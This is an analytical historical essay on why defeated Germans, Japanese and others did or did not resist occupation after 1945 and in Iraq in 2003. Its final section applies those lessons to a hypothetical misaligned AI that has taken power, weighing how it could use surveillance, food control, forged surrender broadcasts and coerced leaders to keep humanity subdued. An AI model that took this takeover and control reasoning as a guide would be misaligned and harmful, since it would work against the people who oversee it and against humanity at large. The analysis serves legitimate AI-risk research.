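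The clearest shift in opinion came after the occupation. German pollsters found in 1953 that 14 percent of respondents would vote again for a man like Hitler, compared with 6 percent in 1968. In May 1955, the month the occupation regime ended, 48 percent of West Germans agreed that Hitler would have been one of Germany's greatest statesmen if not for the war. By the spring of 1967, 32 percent agreed and just over half disagreed.

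## Would a harsher occupier have met resistance? The Soviet zone of Germany

The Soviet zone is the closest available test of whether Germans kept the peace because the Western Allies treated them decently, although no comparable polls exist for it. Its roughly 18 million inhabitants had lost the same war under the same regime, but the Soviets treated them much more harshly than the Americans or the British treated the Germans in their zones. The Soviets also could not offer protection from a worse power, because they were the power that West Germans feared.

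The comparison has some flaws. Many of those who most feared the Soviet army had fled west before it arrived. Refugees from the lost eastern provinces soon made up about a quarter of the zone's population. The left had also been strong in Saxony and Thuringia before 1933.

### Rape, dismantling and deportation

After the Russian archives opened, the American historian Norman Naimark wrote the best-known history of the zone. GWonline's summary of the book, *The Russians in Germany*, describes an occupation marked by rape, repression and the plundering of factories.

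Soviet soldiers raped German women on an enormous scale, especially in the spring and summer of 1945. The historian Elizabeth Heineman noted in 1996 that estimates ranged from tens of thousands of rapes to two million. The rapes continued, less often, until Soviet commanders confined their troops to guarded bases in the winter of 1947–48. *Revolution and Counterrevolution in the Soviet Occupied Zone of Germany, 1945-46* (Naimark 1991) reports that German Communists periodically complained about the soldiers' behaviour. Walter Ulbricht, the most powerful of the Communists returned from exile in Moscow, was furious that anyone raised the subject. But Naimark also found widespread friendly contact between soldiers and civilians in the first two years.

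The Soviets took reparations by removing machinery, whole factories and the second track from many railway lines. By common estimates, the zone lost around 30 percent of its industrial capacity. More than 70,000 reparations officials worked there, and the military government could not control them. Marshal Vasily Sokolovsky, a senior Soviet commander, several times promised the Communist leader Wilhelm Pieck that a particular factory would stay, then discovered he had no authority over it. One Soviet officer, driving through Berlin with a German Communist, pointed out the reparations officials' houses as the places where "the enemy" lived.

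The Soviets also took people. In February 1945 the NKVD, the Soviet secret police, ordered its officers to conscript German men aged 17 to 50 who could work and carry a weapon. The order applied to the areas that four Soviet army groups were conquering, most of them east of the Oder. Kilian points out in *Die Häftlinge in den sowjetischen Speziallagern der Jahre 1945-1950* that it supplied labour for the Soviet Union but also removed possible fighters in advance. The order also required officers to kill proven terrorists and saboteurs on the spot, without defining either offence. In October 1946 the Soviets deported more than 2,000 scientists and engineers in a single operation, most with their families.

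### The special camps

In April 1945 Lavrenty Beria, the head of the NKVD, listed the people his officers were to arrest in Germany. The list included suspected saboteurs, anyone with a secret radio transmitter or arms store, active Nazi Party members, Gestapo men, senior administrators and newspaper editors. The NKVD put the people it arrested in ten "special camps", two of them on the sites of the Nazi concentration camps at Buchenwald and Sachsenhausen.

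The Americans also arrested people for the positions they had held, but most of their internees eventually got a hearing. Volkhard Knigge, the director of the Buchenwald memorial, told Deutsche Welle that nobody in the Soviet camp there investigated whether a prisoner was personally guilty.

Müller (2006), in *Sowjetische Speziallager in der SBZ/DDR von 1945*, regards Beria's order as a typical wartime measure for securing the area behind an advancing army. The order did not mention punishing Nazi criminals. The Soviets had relied heavily on partisans themselves and had heard Goebbels's propaganda, so they expected fanatical resistance. They arrested about 90 percent of the internees they held without trial in 1945, and did not change the policy when they found the population tired of war.

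Soviet records list 122,671 German prisoners, of whom 42,889 died of hunger and disease and 756 were shot. Greiner (2012), in *Verdrängter Terror*, reports that historians now generally accept higher figures of about 154,000 German prisoners and at least 44,000 deaths, which means nearly three in ten died. Naimark's estimates of 240,000 prisoners and 95,000 deaths appear to be too high.

According to the Buchenwald Memorial, 7,113 people died in the camp there, more than three-quarters of them during the winter of 1946–47, after the Soviets cut the rations. In December 1946, Moscow demanded 27,500 prisoners from the zone's camps and prisons for its coal mines. Kilian found that the camps and prisons could supply only 4,579 men fit to work.

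The share of prisoners held on Werwolf charges was probably small. Beria reported to Stalin that his men had arrested 69,624 people in Germany by 1 September 1945, of whom 2,584, just under 4 percent, were arrested for belonging to illegal sabotage or terror groups. That summer the Soviets moved about 3,660 prisoners from Bautzen, in Saxony, to a camp in Upper Silesia. In the transport lists, Kilian counted 97 people accused of sabotage or terrorism and three accused of belonging to the Werwolf. Neither source covers arrests made the following year, and some suspects may be listed under other headings.

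Many of the Werwolf suspects were teenagers. Prisoners aged 18 or under made up about 7 percent of the total, according to Müller, and the Soviets often accused them of being partisans. The youngest suspects were twelve, according to *Special camp*, an account of the Berlin camp by the memorial Gedenkstätte Berlin-Hohenschönhausen. In the Erzgebirge, the mountains on the Czech border, local police rounded up boys born in 1929 who had attended a Hitler Youth training camp in the last weeks of the war. The police told people in the boys' villages that the questioning might take a few days. The Hitler Youth camps gave two-week courses in basic military training, but the Soviets tended to treat them as Werwolf schools.

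Kilian was a suspect himself. An informer denounced him in July 1945, soon after the Americans released him as a prisoner of war, and the Soviets held him for more than three years. By his account, they had no grounds. According to Greiner, when the Soviets released about 28,000 internees in 1948, they kept thousands of young Werwolf suspects whom they still considered dangerous. Because so many arrests were doubtful, the number of suspects is a poor measure of resistance.

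### Attacks and hidden weapons

Some of the suspects did have weapons, if Beria's report to Stalin is accurate. He described a Werwolf group of 49 people in Brandenburg with seven hidden stores containing 1,500 anti-tank weapons, 2,500 grenades and 120,000 rounds of ammunition. Two groups in Saxony had about ten members each. The secret police had reason to exaggerate, and they tortured prisoners for confessions. But the retreating German army had left weapons all over the east, so the finds are believable. They suggest that these groups had plenty of weapons but few members.

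Gunfire in the Soviet zone often had nothing to do with German resistance. In *To Know Everything and to Report Everything Worth Knowing*, Naimark (1994) reports that the armed "bandits" who fought the new German police were more often Soviet soldiers or deserters than Germans. These bandits killed large numbers of policemen in the autumn and winter of 1945–46.

Biddiscombe suspects that the Soviets, like the French, had more trouble than the other occupiers, but he also thinks that Soviet savagery largely paralysed the population. Both could be true, because brutality may provoke a few people to violence while frightening many more. The Soviets may also have had more trouble because more Werwolf members were left over from the fighting on the Eastern Front.

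The western Erzgebirge, home to more than 300,000 people, briefly had no foreign troops to fear. The Americans appeared briefly in mid-April 1945 and withdrew, and the Soviets did not arrive until 11 June. Naimark writes that several Nazi and SS groups operated in the mountains after the surrender, but committees made up largely of Communists and Social Democrats took over the towns. In Schwarzenberg, twelve armed workers drove out the Nazi mayor. In Stollberg county, miners had the two largest pits running again by 10 May.

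If fear of foreign soldiers had been the main thing restraining the Nazis, they should have done better in the unoccupied part of the Erzgebirge than anywhere else in Germany. But the area was unoccupied for only a few weeks, and during that time the Nazis could have fought only other Germans.

### Why so little followed

The Soviets removed many of the people who might have fought them. They had detained more than 138,000 Germans by April 1945, mostly in the eastern provinces, and they generally released their prisoners of war later than the Western Allies did. The arrests probably frightened many others, especially since relatives rarely learned what had happened to those arrested.

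But the arrest rate varied from place to place. Müller estimates that the Soviets arrested about 1.1 percent of the population where there had been fighting, 0.7 percent where only the Soviet army had occupied, and 0.4 percent where the Western Allies had arrived first. If arrests had been the main obstacle to an insurgency, one should have been most likely to start where the arrest rate was lowest, such as in the towns of Thuringia, but none started there.

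The Soviets could also rely on many German supporters. The Communist Party had 375,000 members in the zone by December 1945. Some local Communists had been so eager for revolution that they asked Soviet commandants for weapons. Others became mayors, teachers and policemen, and they knew who in their town had been a Nazi. Soviet officers often arrested people at night with the help of German police.

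By 1947 the criminal police had a political branch called K-5, which watched officials and investigated everything from illegal leaflets to hidden guns. It passed thousands of completed cases to the Soviets. According to Naimark, even officials of the ruling party complained that people feared the criminal police as much as they had feared the Gestapo.

This police force helps explain why the zone stayed quiet in the late 1940s, but it explains much less about 1945. The German police had almost no firearms until January 1946, were badly organised, and had recruits who were former members of the SS and the storm troopers. Naimark describes most Germans in the zone at the end of the war as exhausted and apathetic, much as the bombing survey's interviewers had found Germans in the west.

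People who could not bear Soviet rule could also leave. East Germany did not seal its long border with the west until 1952, and in Berlin people could take an underground train to a western sector until 1961. About 2.7 million people left between 1949 and 1961, and many others had gone earlier. Landowners and industrialists were among the first, because the Soviets were seizing their property. Pieck praised the Soviet army for frightening such people away. Some of them might have led a conservative resistance, but they had moved to western cities such as Hamburg and Munich.

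Some people listed as refugees had not gone west. A former K-5 officer said his group signed Soviet forms stating that particular people had fled, without asking what had happened to them.

Escape probably reduced the number of potential rebels, but it was not essential to keeping East Germany quiet. After the government built the Berlin Wall in August 1961, very few people could leave, and no insurgency followed. But by then the state had a large security force and the war had been over for sixteen years.

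### The uprising of June 1953

In October 1949 the zone became the German Democratic Republic. Its ruling party, the SED, was formed in 1946, when the Soviets pushed through a merger of Communists and Social Democrats. Soviet troops remained in the country.

In 1952 the SED began forcing farmers into collectives and pressuring private businesses, and more people left. In May 1953 the government raised work quotas by 10 percent, so many workers had to produce more for the same pay. Stalin had died in March, and his successors told the SED to be less severe. On 11 June the SED announced concessions to farmers, shopkeepers and churches but kept the new quotas.

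On 16 June building workers in East Berlin stopped work and marched to the government's offices. The next day there were strikes and demonstrations in about 700 towns and villages. Estimates of the number of participants range from half a million to more than a million. Besides lower work quotas, the protesters soon demanded free elections and a new government. Crowds broke into party offices and freed prisoners from jails.

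The Soviets declared a state of emergency and sent in tanks. These cleared most city centres by the evening, although some strikes continued for days. At least 55 people died, and the authorities arrested more than 10,000.

The uprising shows that eight quiet years had not meant consent, and that fear had not permanently paralysed people, since some threw stones at tanks. They acted when a concrete grievance affected many workers at once and the government's sudden concessions had made it look weak.

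The strikes were not an insurgency. The strikers had few weapons and little organisation beyond their workplaces, and they gathered in city squares where soldiers could easily disperse them. After the tanks came, people went back to work or left for the west. They had also seen that the Western powers would not help them, so anyone considering an armed campaign had good reason to expect defeat.

### Ukraine and the Baltic states

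In western Ukraine and the Baltic states, the same Soviet security forces fought guerrillas for years. The Ukrainian Insurgent Army, a nationalist force formed during the German occupation, probably had between 25,000 and 40,000 fighters at its peak in 1944. Soviet troops killed its commander, Roman Shukhevych, in 1950, but small groups survived for several more years. Lithuanian partisans numbered about 30,000 in 1945 and kept up organised resistance until around 1953. Latvia and Estonia had smaller movements. In Poland, Kilian writes, the NKVD in effect waged war on the Home Army, the underground force that had fought the Germans.

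Fear did not prevent any of these wars. Soviet forces displayed dead guerrillas in town squares and deported their families. By their own count, they killed more than 100,000 people they classed as insurgents in western Ukraine, and in March 1949 they deported over 90,000 people from the three Baltic countries. Greiner calls Soviet repression in the German zone comparatively moderate, though she notes that historians have not yet properly compared it with that in Ukraine or the Baltic states. Savagery may have largely paralysed the Germans, but it did not paralyse people who experienced more of it.

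The guerrillas had several advantages over the Werwolf. Many had served in police or army units under the Germans and kept their weapons. The Ukrainians already had an army with officers and hiding places when the front passed over them, whereas Prützmann had been recruiting for only a few months. The guerrillas could hide in large forests, and farmers fed them, partly because they expected the Soviets to take their land. In the German zone, the Soviets broke up large estates in 1945 and gave much of the land to small farmers and refugees, and the SED did not begin collectivisation until 1952.

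Young men in the Baltic states also had a strong reason to hide in the forest, because the Soviet army was conscripting them. Lithuanians who did nothing could end up fighting for the Soviets in Germany. Germans might be sent to a camp even if they did nothing, but most were able to live at home. Germans who disliked Soviet rule could also take a train to West Berlin, which Lithuanians could not do.

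Resisters in the Baltic states and western Ukraine also had a different cause. The Soviet Union had annexed these territories, so the resisters were fighting for a country that would otherwise disappear. Germans in the Soviet zone expected a German state of some kind, and the Soviets said publicly that they wanted a united one. The Germans' only existing guerrilla movement was the discredited Werwolf. Baltic and Ukrainian fighters could also hope for help from Britain and the United States, which had just defeated Germany.

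These differences all favour the same outcome, so the comparison cannot show which mattered most. It does suggest that harsh treatment produces an insurgency only when people also have an organisation, a cause and somewhere to hide.

Good treatment was not necessary to keep Germany quiet. The Soviets removed factories and let tens of thousands of prisoners starve, while the Americans were sending food, but the Soviets faced no insurgency either. Force explains more of the calm than good treatment does, but the Ukrainian and Baltic wars show that force alone was not enough. Exhaustion, a discredited cause and the lack of trained men explain the calm in the Soviet zone about as well as in the western zones.

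Decent treatment may have mattered more for whether people accepted the governments that followed. A reviewer of Naimark's history, quoted by the bookseller Valore, says it shows that the rapes undermined the East German government long before that government existed. In 1953 the government needed Soviet tanks to survive, and more than 300,000 people left the country. That September, West German voters re-elected Konrad Adenauer, the chancellor who had tied their country closely to its former occupiers.

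## Did the explanations hold in Iraq after 2003?

American and British troops invaded Iraq on 20 March 2003 and took Baghdad within three weeks. On 1 May President George W. Bush announced that major combat was over. An insurgency followed. By the end of 2011, hostile action had killed roughly 3,500 American soldiers in Iraq, only about a hundred of them before Bush's announcement. Most explanations for the lack of resistance in 1945 come from people who studied Germany and Japan, so Iraq can be used to test them on a case they were not based on.

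### Dower's warning

In the autumn of 2002, policymakers in Washington began looking at occupied Germany and Japan as possible models for Iraq. According to the introduction to the historian John Dower's *The Other Japanese Occupation* (2003), some had reputedly read his book on occupied Japan. Dower thought the comparison was dangerous. History News Network's *John Dower* quotes a January 2003 statement in which he and thirty-five colleagues called the plans for Iraq "a historical mistake".

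In *Warning from history*, an interview from shortly before the invasion, Dower (2003) said that Japan offered "no model whatsoever" for Iraq. His first reason was legitimacy. Japan had started the war, so its neighbours and most Japanese accepted that the victors had a right to be there. He expected people in Iraq and across the Middle East to dispute any such right. Japan also had an emperor who changed sides smoothly, officials who stayed in their jobs, and a population without Iraq's tribal and religious factions. It had no oil for outsiders to fight over. And the Americans of 1945 had wanted to rebuild a country, whereas Bush had campaigned against nation-building.

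Dower made this argument before the invasion, which makes it more impressive than the many later explanations. But he mostly discussed whether democracy would take root, and he did not forecast a guerrilla war. He also listed so many differences that the failure in Iraq cannot show which ones he was right about.

### The dispute over troop numbers

The army's war games had suggested an invasion force of 400,000. Fallows (2004), in *Blind Into Baghdad*, reports that Donald Rumsfeld, the Secretary of Defense, thought the right number was closer to 75,000. Slightly more than 200,000 American soldiers were around Iraq when the war began. The generals wanted a large force mainly for the weeks after victory. Conrad Crane, a historian at the Army War College, told Fallows that successful occupiers "go in real heavy and then draw down fast", as the Americans had done in Germany.

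On 25 February 2003 Senator Carl Levin asked the army chief of staff, General Eric Shinseki, how many soldiers an occupation would need. Shinseki tried to avoid the question, then said "something on the order of several hundred thousand". Two days later Rumsfeld's deputy, Paul Wolfowitz, told the House Budget Committee (2003) that such estimates were "wildly off the mark". He found it hard to imagine that keeping order would take more troops than winning the war.

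That had been true of Japan, but only because the Japanese government disarmed its own forces. Wolfowitz's precedent was northern Iraq, not Japan. The Kurds there had lived outside Saddam Hussein's control since 1991, and no American ground troops had been needed. He called the region reasonably stable, although its two main parties had fought a civil war in the 1990s.

The army assigned 148,000 soldiers to secure Iraq, according to the Center for Public Integrity, or about six per thousand inhabitants. RAND's *What Have We Learned About Establishing Internal Security in Nation-Building?* gives a rough minimum, based on successful cases, of ten per thousand, or 250,000 for Iraq. The more common standard of twenty would have required 500,000. Two writers quoted in Crooked Timber's *The Assassin's Gate* (2005) point out that the United States could not have sustained such a deployment, because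 it needed a second soldier at home for every one in Iraq and had only a million in the whole army.

Iraq's ratio was low by these standards, but slightly higher than Japan's at the end of 1945. More troops might well have stopped the looting in Baghdad, but five or six per thousand people were enough in Japan, so troop numbers cannot explain why Iraq turned out so differently.

### De-Baathification and the army

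Crane and his colleagues had reviewed earlier occupations for the army in late 2002. They described how the Americans in Germany had removed Nazis without completely dismantling the bureaucracy or barring everyone who had held a responsible post. They also advised against breaking up the Iraqi army.

L. Paul Bremer, who arrived in May 2003 to run the occupation, issued two orders that month. The first barred the top four ranks of Saddam's Baath Party from public jobs and removed any party member from the top three levels of management in each ministry. The second dissolved the armed forces, the defence ministry and the security services, putting several hundred thousand men out of work.

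Bremer later said that the first order followed Eisenhower's example in Germany and was much milder. It did remove a smaller share of the population. According to Goldstein (2012), in *The Afghanistan Experience*, the Americans had removed 373,762 people from their posts in Germany by June 1946, or about 2 percent of the population of their zone. Estimates for Iraq range from about 20,000 to 100,000 people, or at most 0.4 percent of the population.

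Germany's purge was stricter but did not produce an insurgency, so severity alone cannot explain the reaction in Iraq. The politics of the two purges also differed. Germans judged other Germans in local tribunals, and most of the accused could expect a fine or an amnesty. In Iraq, Ahmed Chalabi, a politician who had returned from exile, took charge of the process. Many Sunni Arabs, who had held most of the senior posts under Saddam, concluded that the purge was aimed at them as a community.

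Dissolving the army also had a precedent, because the Allies had abolished the German and Japanese armed forces. But in 1945 German soldiers went into camps, and Japan's own ministries disarmed their men before sending them home. Most Iraqi soldiers had already gone home by May 2003, many with their guns. Bremer argued that there was no army left to dissolve, and that Shiite conscripts would not have come back to serve under the old officers. He may have been right about the conscripts, but the order also left trained officers without jobs and, at first, without pay. He agreed in late June to pay most of them, after American soldiers shot two men dead at a protest by former troops.

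### Werwolf in the speeches of August 2003

On 19 August 2003 a truck bomb destroyed the United Nations headquarters in Baghdad. Six days later Rumsfeld and Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser, spoke to a veterans' convention in San Antonio. Rice, in *Remarks to Veterans of Foreign Wars* (2003), asked for patience and said that SS officers called "werewolves" had attacked Allied troops and the Germans who worked with them, "much like today's Baathist and Fedayeen remnants". Rumsfeld mentioned the murder of the mayor of Aachen, snipers as young as ten, and plots against factories and railways, and asked whether this sounded familiar.

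An article in Slate replied that it did not. The mayor had died before Germany surrendered, and the army's official history of the occupation mentions the Werwolf only twice, in passing. An officer in Hesse who looked into rumours of attacks on American soldiers found no attacks in four months. The article also quoted the German historian Golo Mann, who saw "no sign" of the guerrilla activity the Allies had expected.

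Mann's claim goes too far, given the sabotage that Biddiscombe records and the bombs at the denazification tribunals in 1946. Some Germans did attack the occupiers and their helpers, as Rice said, but she was wrong about the scale and wrong to describe the attackers as SS officers, since many were teenagers.

*Lessons Learned*, the comparative chapter of RAND's *America's Role in Nation-Building*, puts American combat deaths after the surrender at zero in both Germany and Japan. Biddiscombe's count of thousands of dead does not contradict this, because he includes many other victims. RAND's figure was the most damaging fact for both speeches because Rice and Rumsfeld were speaking to Americans about American losses. By late August, more American soldiers had died in Iraq since Bush's announcement than during the invasion, though many of these later deaths were accidents.

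Rumsfeld was still comparing Iraq with post-war Germany on 30 October 2003, when he said at a briefing that Iraq had a cabinet after four months and Germany had taken fourteen (Department of Defense 2003). Germany had no national cabinet until September 1949, so he must have meant some lesser body. American soldiers were also under armed attack in Iraq, but had not been in occupied Germany.

### The conditions compared

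| Condition | Germany, 1945 | Japan, 1945 | Iraq, 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exhaustion and visible defeat | Both | Exhaustion; defeat less visible | Exhaustion; short war |
| Surrender by a recognised authority | Yes, but arrested two weeks later | Yes | No |
| Occupying troops per thousand people | About 100 in the American sector | About 5 | About 6 |
| Shared outside threat | Fear of the Soviet army | The same, mainly among leaders | None that most Iraqis agreed on |
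| Promise to leave | None | Written, with conditions | Spoken, with conditions |
| Working administration | Local | National and local | Badly damaged |
| Soldiers of the old army | Mostly in camps | Disarmed by their own ministries | At home, often armed |

Iraqis had plenty of reasons to be tired after eight years of war with Iran, the Gulf War of 1991 and twelve years of economic sanctions. But the invasion ended quickly, and many Iraqi units never fought a battle that could have convinced them they had lost. RAND's researchers suspected that the quicker and less bloody a victory is, the harder it is to keep order afterwards.

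Goldstein makes a similar argument about Afghanistan, where the Americans also tried to spare civilians. She thinks Germans and Japanese complied because the Allies had shattered their societies, and that a limited war leaves people able to resist. Gaza is a hard case for this view. In December 2023 Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, cited Germany and Japan as successful examples of the "deradicalisation" he wanted there. By the ceasefire of October 2025 the war had damaged most of Gaza's buildings, yet Hamas still had armed men in the streets. Destruction may do little to stop people fighting unless their leaders also give up.

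No Iraqi leader surrendered. Saddam went into hiding and released recordings urging Iraqis to fight, whereas no German of comparable standing did so after Hitler's death. American soldiers captured Saddam in December 2003, but the fighting grew worse the next year, so by then the insurgents did not depend on him.

Edelstein thought Iraq met none of his three conditions for a successful occupation. He published this in the summer of 2004, when the insurgency was a year old, so he was explaining it rather than predicting it. He is persuasive about the lack of a shared threat. Many Sunni Arabs feared Iran, but the Americans were working with Shiite parties that Iran had sheltered.

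Wolfowitz told Congress that American forces in Iraq would "stay as long as necessary and leave as soon as possible", which is roughly what the Potsdam Declaration had promised Japan. Iraqis had less reason to believe it, because many suspected that the Americans had come for the oil. The formal return of sovereignty in June 2004 did not stop the insurgency, perhaps because the American army stayed, although it had also stayed in Japan after the occupation ended in 1952.

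The Iraqi administration broke down almost at once. Looters stripped most of the ministries in Baghdad while American soldiers looked on, and policemen went home. By mid-April, war damage and looting had cut the city's electricity to a fifth of its earlier level, and three months later it had recovered only to half. In Japan, MacArthur had working ministries to carry out his orders. He also had visible military power behind him. Goldstein notes that 462 heavy bombers flew over Tokyo Bay on the day of the surrender.

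Iraq's insurgents also had outside help, unlike the Werwolf, which had been weakened by isolation. Foreign fighters crossed into Iraq, mostly from Syria, and Iran armed Shiite militias. The Army War College team had listed securing the borders as an urgent task.

### What one failure can prove

Iraq differed from Germany and Japan in so many ways that we cannot tell from its insurgency which difference mattered. That would require a country that had everything Japan had except, for example, a working government. But Iraq did have a weary population, a conditional promise of withdrawal and about as many foreign soldiers per inhabitant as Japan, so those three conditions together were not enough to prevent an insurgency.

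Comparing groups within Iraq helps a little more. In the spring of 2004, the militia of the Shiite cleric Muqtada al-Sadr fought the Americans for two months. According to The New York Review of Books, it disrupted their supply lines so badly that Bremer considered rationing food for the Americans in Baghdad's fortified Green Zone. Although Shiites had gained the most from Saddam's fall, their leaders promised support against al-Sadr but gave none. Only the Kurds were ready to side with the Americans.

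The Kurdish region stayed mostly quiet with few American troops. It had its own government and soldiers, and the Kurds feared that Baghdad might rule them again. This fits the explanations based on a shared threat and a working administration, and it counts against the one based on troop numbers. But the Americans had protected the Kurds for twelve years and had never defeated them, so the Kurds' reasons for cooperating may not apply to a conquered enemy.

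The western province of Anbar is a closer parallel, because its Sunni Arabs had been fighting the Americans. From late 2006 many of their tribes changed sides, after al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq began killing their leaders and taking over their smuggling routes. Violence fell sharply in 2007 and 2008. The shared enemy was probably a major reason, but Bush had also sent about 30,000 more troops, and the Americans were paying local guards, who eventually numbered around 100,000. Many of these guards were former insurgents, and some had served in the army that Bremer dissolved.

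## Which of these conditions could a hostile AI reproduce?

Some writers on AI risk also study how small forces have subdued large populations, to learn whether a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend and would reject, could take power from humanity and keep it. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the International AI Safety Report found current systems cannot make humanity lose control. To do so, they would have to get much better at planning on their own over long periods, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Axios also cites recent cases in which AI agents acted maliciously without human direction.

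Most of these writers discuss how an AI might win a conflict. Germany and Japan in 1945 are more relevant to how the victor would control the people it had defeated. Nobody has observed an AI in that position, so any judgement about what one could do is an inference from how people behaved under human occupiers.

### Conquests as precedents

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) makes the best-known historical argument that a small force with somewhat better technology and cunning can sometimes conquer a far larger society. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168. Afonso de Albuquerque, who usually had about a thousand soldiers, carried out a Portuguese plan to seize strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513. An AI might therefore not need to be stronger than the rest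 of the world combined.

Critics replied that European diseases were responsible for much of the conquest of the Americas. Kokotajlo at first conceded that the lesson might hold only in times of chaos, but withdrew the concession after reading three long histories. Afonso is the best example for Kokotajlo's later view, because plague played no part in his success. But Afonso wanted ports, and did not have to govern the empires behind them.

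These conquests are much less impressive as examples of preventing resistance. Cortés ruled the Aztec capital through its captive emperor for some months before the city revolted and his men had to fight their way out. In Peru, the Spaniards' puppet ruler, Manco Inca, escaped and led a rebellion that wiped out four columns of reinforcements. Spain took about forty years to gain full control. Longer lists of precedents include the Normans in England, who spent roughly five years putting down revolts, and the East India Company, whose own Indian soldiers mutinied in 1857. An AI whose victory resembled these should expect insurgencies.

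Such lists also depend on who makes them. Someone who thinks an AI could take over will think of Pizarro, while a doubter will think of Napoleon's army in Spain. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) tried to reduce this problem by collecting whole classes of comparable events as a starting point for forecasts, but conceded that superhuman AI is in a real sense unprecedented. Germany and Japan are also selected cases, since people study them for having stayed quiet.

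Another argument is based on numbers rather than precedents. Developing an AI system takes far more computing power than running it. Suppose that training one takes 10³⁰ calculations and running each copy takes 10¹⁴ per second. The computers that trained it could then run about 300 million copies for a year. If each copy could do a skilled person's desk work and they all cooperated against humanity, they would be an enormous opponent even if none were cleverer than a human expert.

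The assumption that the AI systems would all cooperate is weak, because systems built for different purposes might have conflicting goals. People who saw a takeover coming would also have a strong reason to unite against it. Even if the systems did cooperate, 300 million desk workers would not be an occupying army. The occupation of Japan relied on Japanese policemen, railwaymen and clerks to carry out the orders of MacArthur's staff.

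### Could an AI and humanity make a deal?

The philosopher Simon Goldstein (not the Goldstein who compared Afghanistan with 1945) bases *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* on the bargaining model of war rather than on past conquests. James Fearon, one of the two political scientists who studied why Japan had no civil war, set out the model in 1995.

In the model, an AI and humanity compete for resources with a total value of 1. War destroys a share *d*, and the winner takes the rest. If the AI's chance of winning is *p*, it can expect *p*(1 − *d*) from war on average, and humanity can expect (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). These amounts add up to 1 − *d*, while peace leaves the full 1 to divide, so some deal gives both sides more than fighting would. If the chances are even and war would destroy a fifth of the resources, each side can expect 0.4 from war and should prefer any deal that gives it more.

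Goldstein thinks such deals could easily fail. AI capabilities are hard to measure, so the two sides might disagree about who would win a war. The AI's power would also probably keep growing. If humanity's chance of winning fell from 50 percent to 10 percent, war would be worth only 0.08 to humanity, and the AI could demand new terms. People who foresaw this might decide to fight before their odds got worse.

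His third reason is a lack of symmetry. Armies spare each other's civilians partly because each has civilians of its own to protect. An AI might have no civilians, cities or territory, so people would have nothing comparable to threaten or spare.

That last problem already existed in 1945. Once they had surrendered, neither the Germans nor the Japanese could retaliate against American cities. They had to rely on limits on the American side, including law, public opinion, soldiers who wanted to leave, and a government that wanted stable trading partners. A defeated humanity would likewise depend on the AI's internal limits, but might have no way to find out what they were.

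*The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* presents a more hopeful view, that rational parties who can communicate should compromise even if they want entirely different things, because war usually leaves them worse off than trade. A commenter on the online introduction to Goldstein's paper, *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, objected that the analysis assumes an AI someone can negotiate with, when the danger might be more like a tsunami. Goldstein partly accepts this limit, saying that his analysis covers AI systems with roughly human-level power and would not apply to systems as far above people as people are above ants.

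Similarly, the comparison with 1945 is useful only when considering an AI that is strong enough to win but still has to take people's actions into account.

### The conditions compared

The right-hand column is inference.

| Condition in 1945 | Could a hostile AI reproduce it? |
|---|---|
| Visible defeat and exhaustion | Yes in principle, through a destructive war |
| Dependence on the victor for food | Yes in principle |
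| Surveillance and fear of punishment | Yes in principle, perhaps better than human occupiers |
| No ally coming to help | Yes, if the AI had no rival |
| A surrender order that people trusted | Doubtful |
| A believable promise of self-rule | Very difficult |
| A shared outside threat | Only if the AI had a rival |
| A discredited cause | Probably not |
| Soldiers and local officials | Only with human helpers or much better robots |

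### Ruin, food and surveillance

Any force that could defeat humanity could presumably leave it as ruined as Germany was in 1945. But an AI would need electricity, factories and working computers, and a war that flattened cities would destroy many of them. A quick and nearly bloodless takeover would keep this infrastructure intact, but people might then not accept that they had lost, as may have happened in Iraq in 2003.

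Exhaustion would not last either, as the French found in the Ruhr in 1923. The Allies needed quiet for only several years, until Germany and Japan had governments of their own. An AI that meant to rule permanently would eventually have to deal with people who had never seen the war.

Control of food looks easier to reproduce, since modern cities depend on distant farms, fuel and transport even more than Essen did in 1947. But German control of rations did not prevent resistance in wartime Warsaw, because the Poles had no hope that the Germans would feed them properly. So an AI would have to feed people fairly reliably, and people would have to believe that it meant to continue.

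An AI would probably have its largest advantage over the occupiers of 1945 in surveillance. Reading letters, listening to calls and following suspects used to take enormous numbers of people. By 1989 East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 full-time employees, and many more informers, in a country of some 16 million. Software could do much of the reading and listening.

It might also make threats more effective. Canadian troops burned Friesoythe over a false rumour, but an occupier that knew who had cut a cable could punish that person and leave the neighbours alone, giving them less reason to join him. Fearon and Laitin's idea that capable states stop rebellions while they are small also supports this. But a person or machine would still have to arrest the saboteur.

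An AI that controlled the whole world would also leave resisters without an outside ally, whereas Lithuanian and Ukrainian partisans could at least hope for Western help.

### Who could surrender for humanity?

An AI might coerce a president or a general into ordering people to stop fighting, but people discount a prisoner's orders. Many of General Wainwright's soldiers did so in 1942, and the captive Aztec emperor could not hold his capital for Cortés. Hirohito, by contrast, was not a prisoner when he announced Japan's surrender.

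Easy forgery would make a surrender announcement harder to believe. Onoda rejected genuine leaflets and family photographs as fakes even though convincing fakes took effort to make at the time. People who know that software can imitate any face or voice have much better grounds for doubt. Someone who saw a president announce a surrender to an AI would have to consider that the AI had made the recording, because a fake would look exactly like a real announcement.

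The Japanese overcame such doubts by sending people in person, from the three princes in 1945 to Onoda's old commander in 1974. An AI could do the same only if it had human messengers whom the fighters already trusted and did not suspect of acting under threat.

Forgery would also hurt the resistance. People planning an uprising need to know whether a call to arms or a message from another group is real. If nobody could trust messages, a surrender order might fail, but so might any attempt to organise on a large scale. Many small groups could end up fighting on alone, rather like the Japanese holdouts, who caused trouble where they hid but did not threaten the occupation of Japan.

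There is also nobody today who could order all the world's armed forces to disarm, as Hirohito could with about seven million Japanese servicemen. An AI would have to obtain surrenders from nearly two hundred countries one by one, and a government still fighting could tell everyone else that the war was not over.

The German case suggests that a victor doesn't need a surrender order from a trusted authority once it has captured or destroyed most of the enemy's forces. An AI in that position would already have overcome resistance by force, which it could do only if it had enough force to begin with.

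### A promise to leave

An AI that had taken over the world would probably intend to stay, since it would have no home to return to. By Edelstein's definition, that would make it a conqueror rather than an occupier. He drew his three conditions for a successful occupation from cases that exclude conquest.

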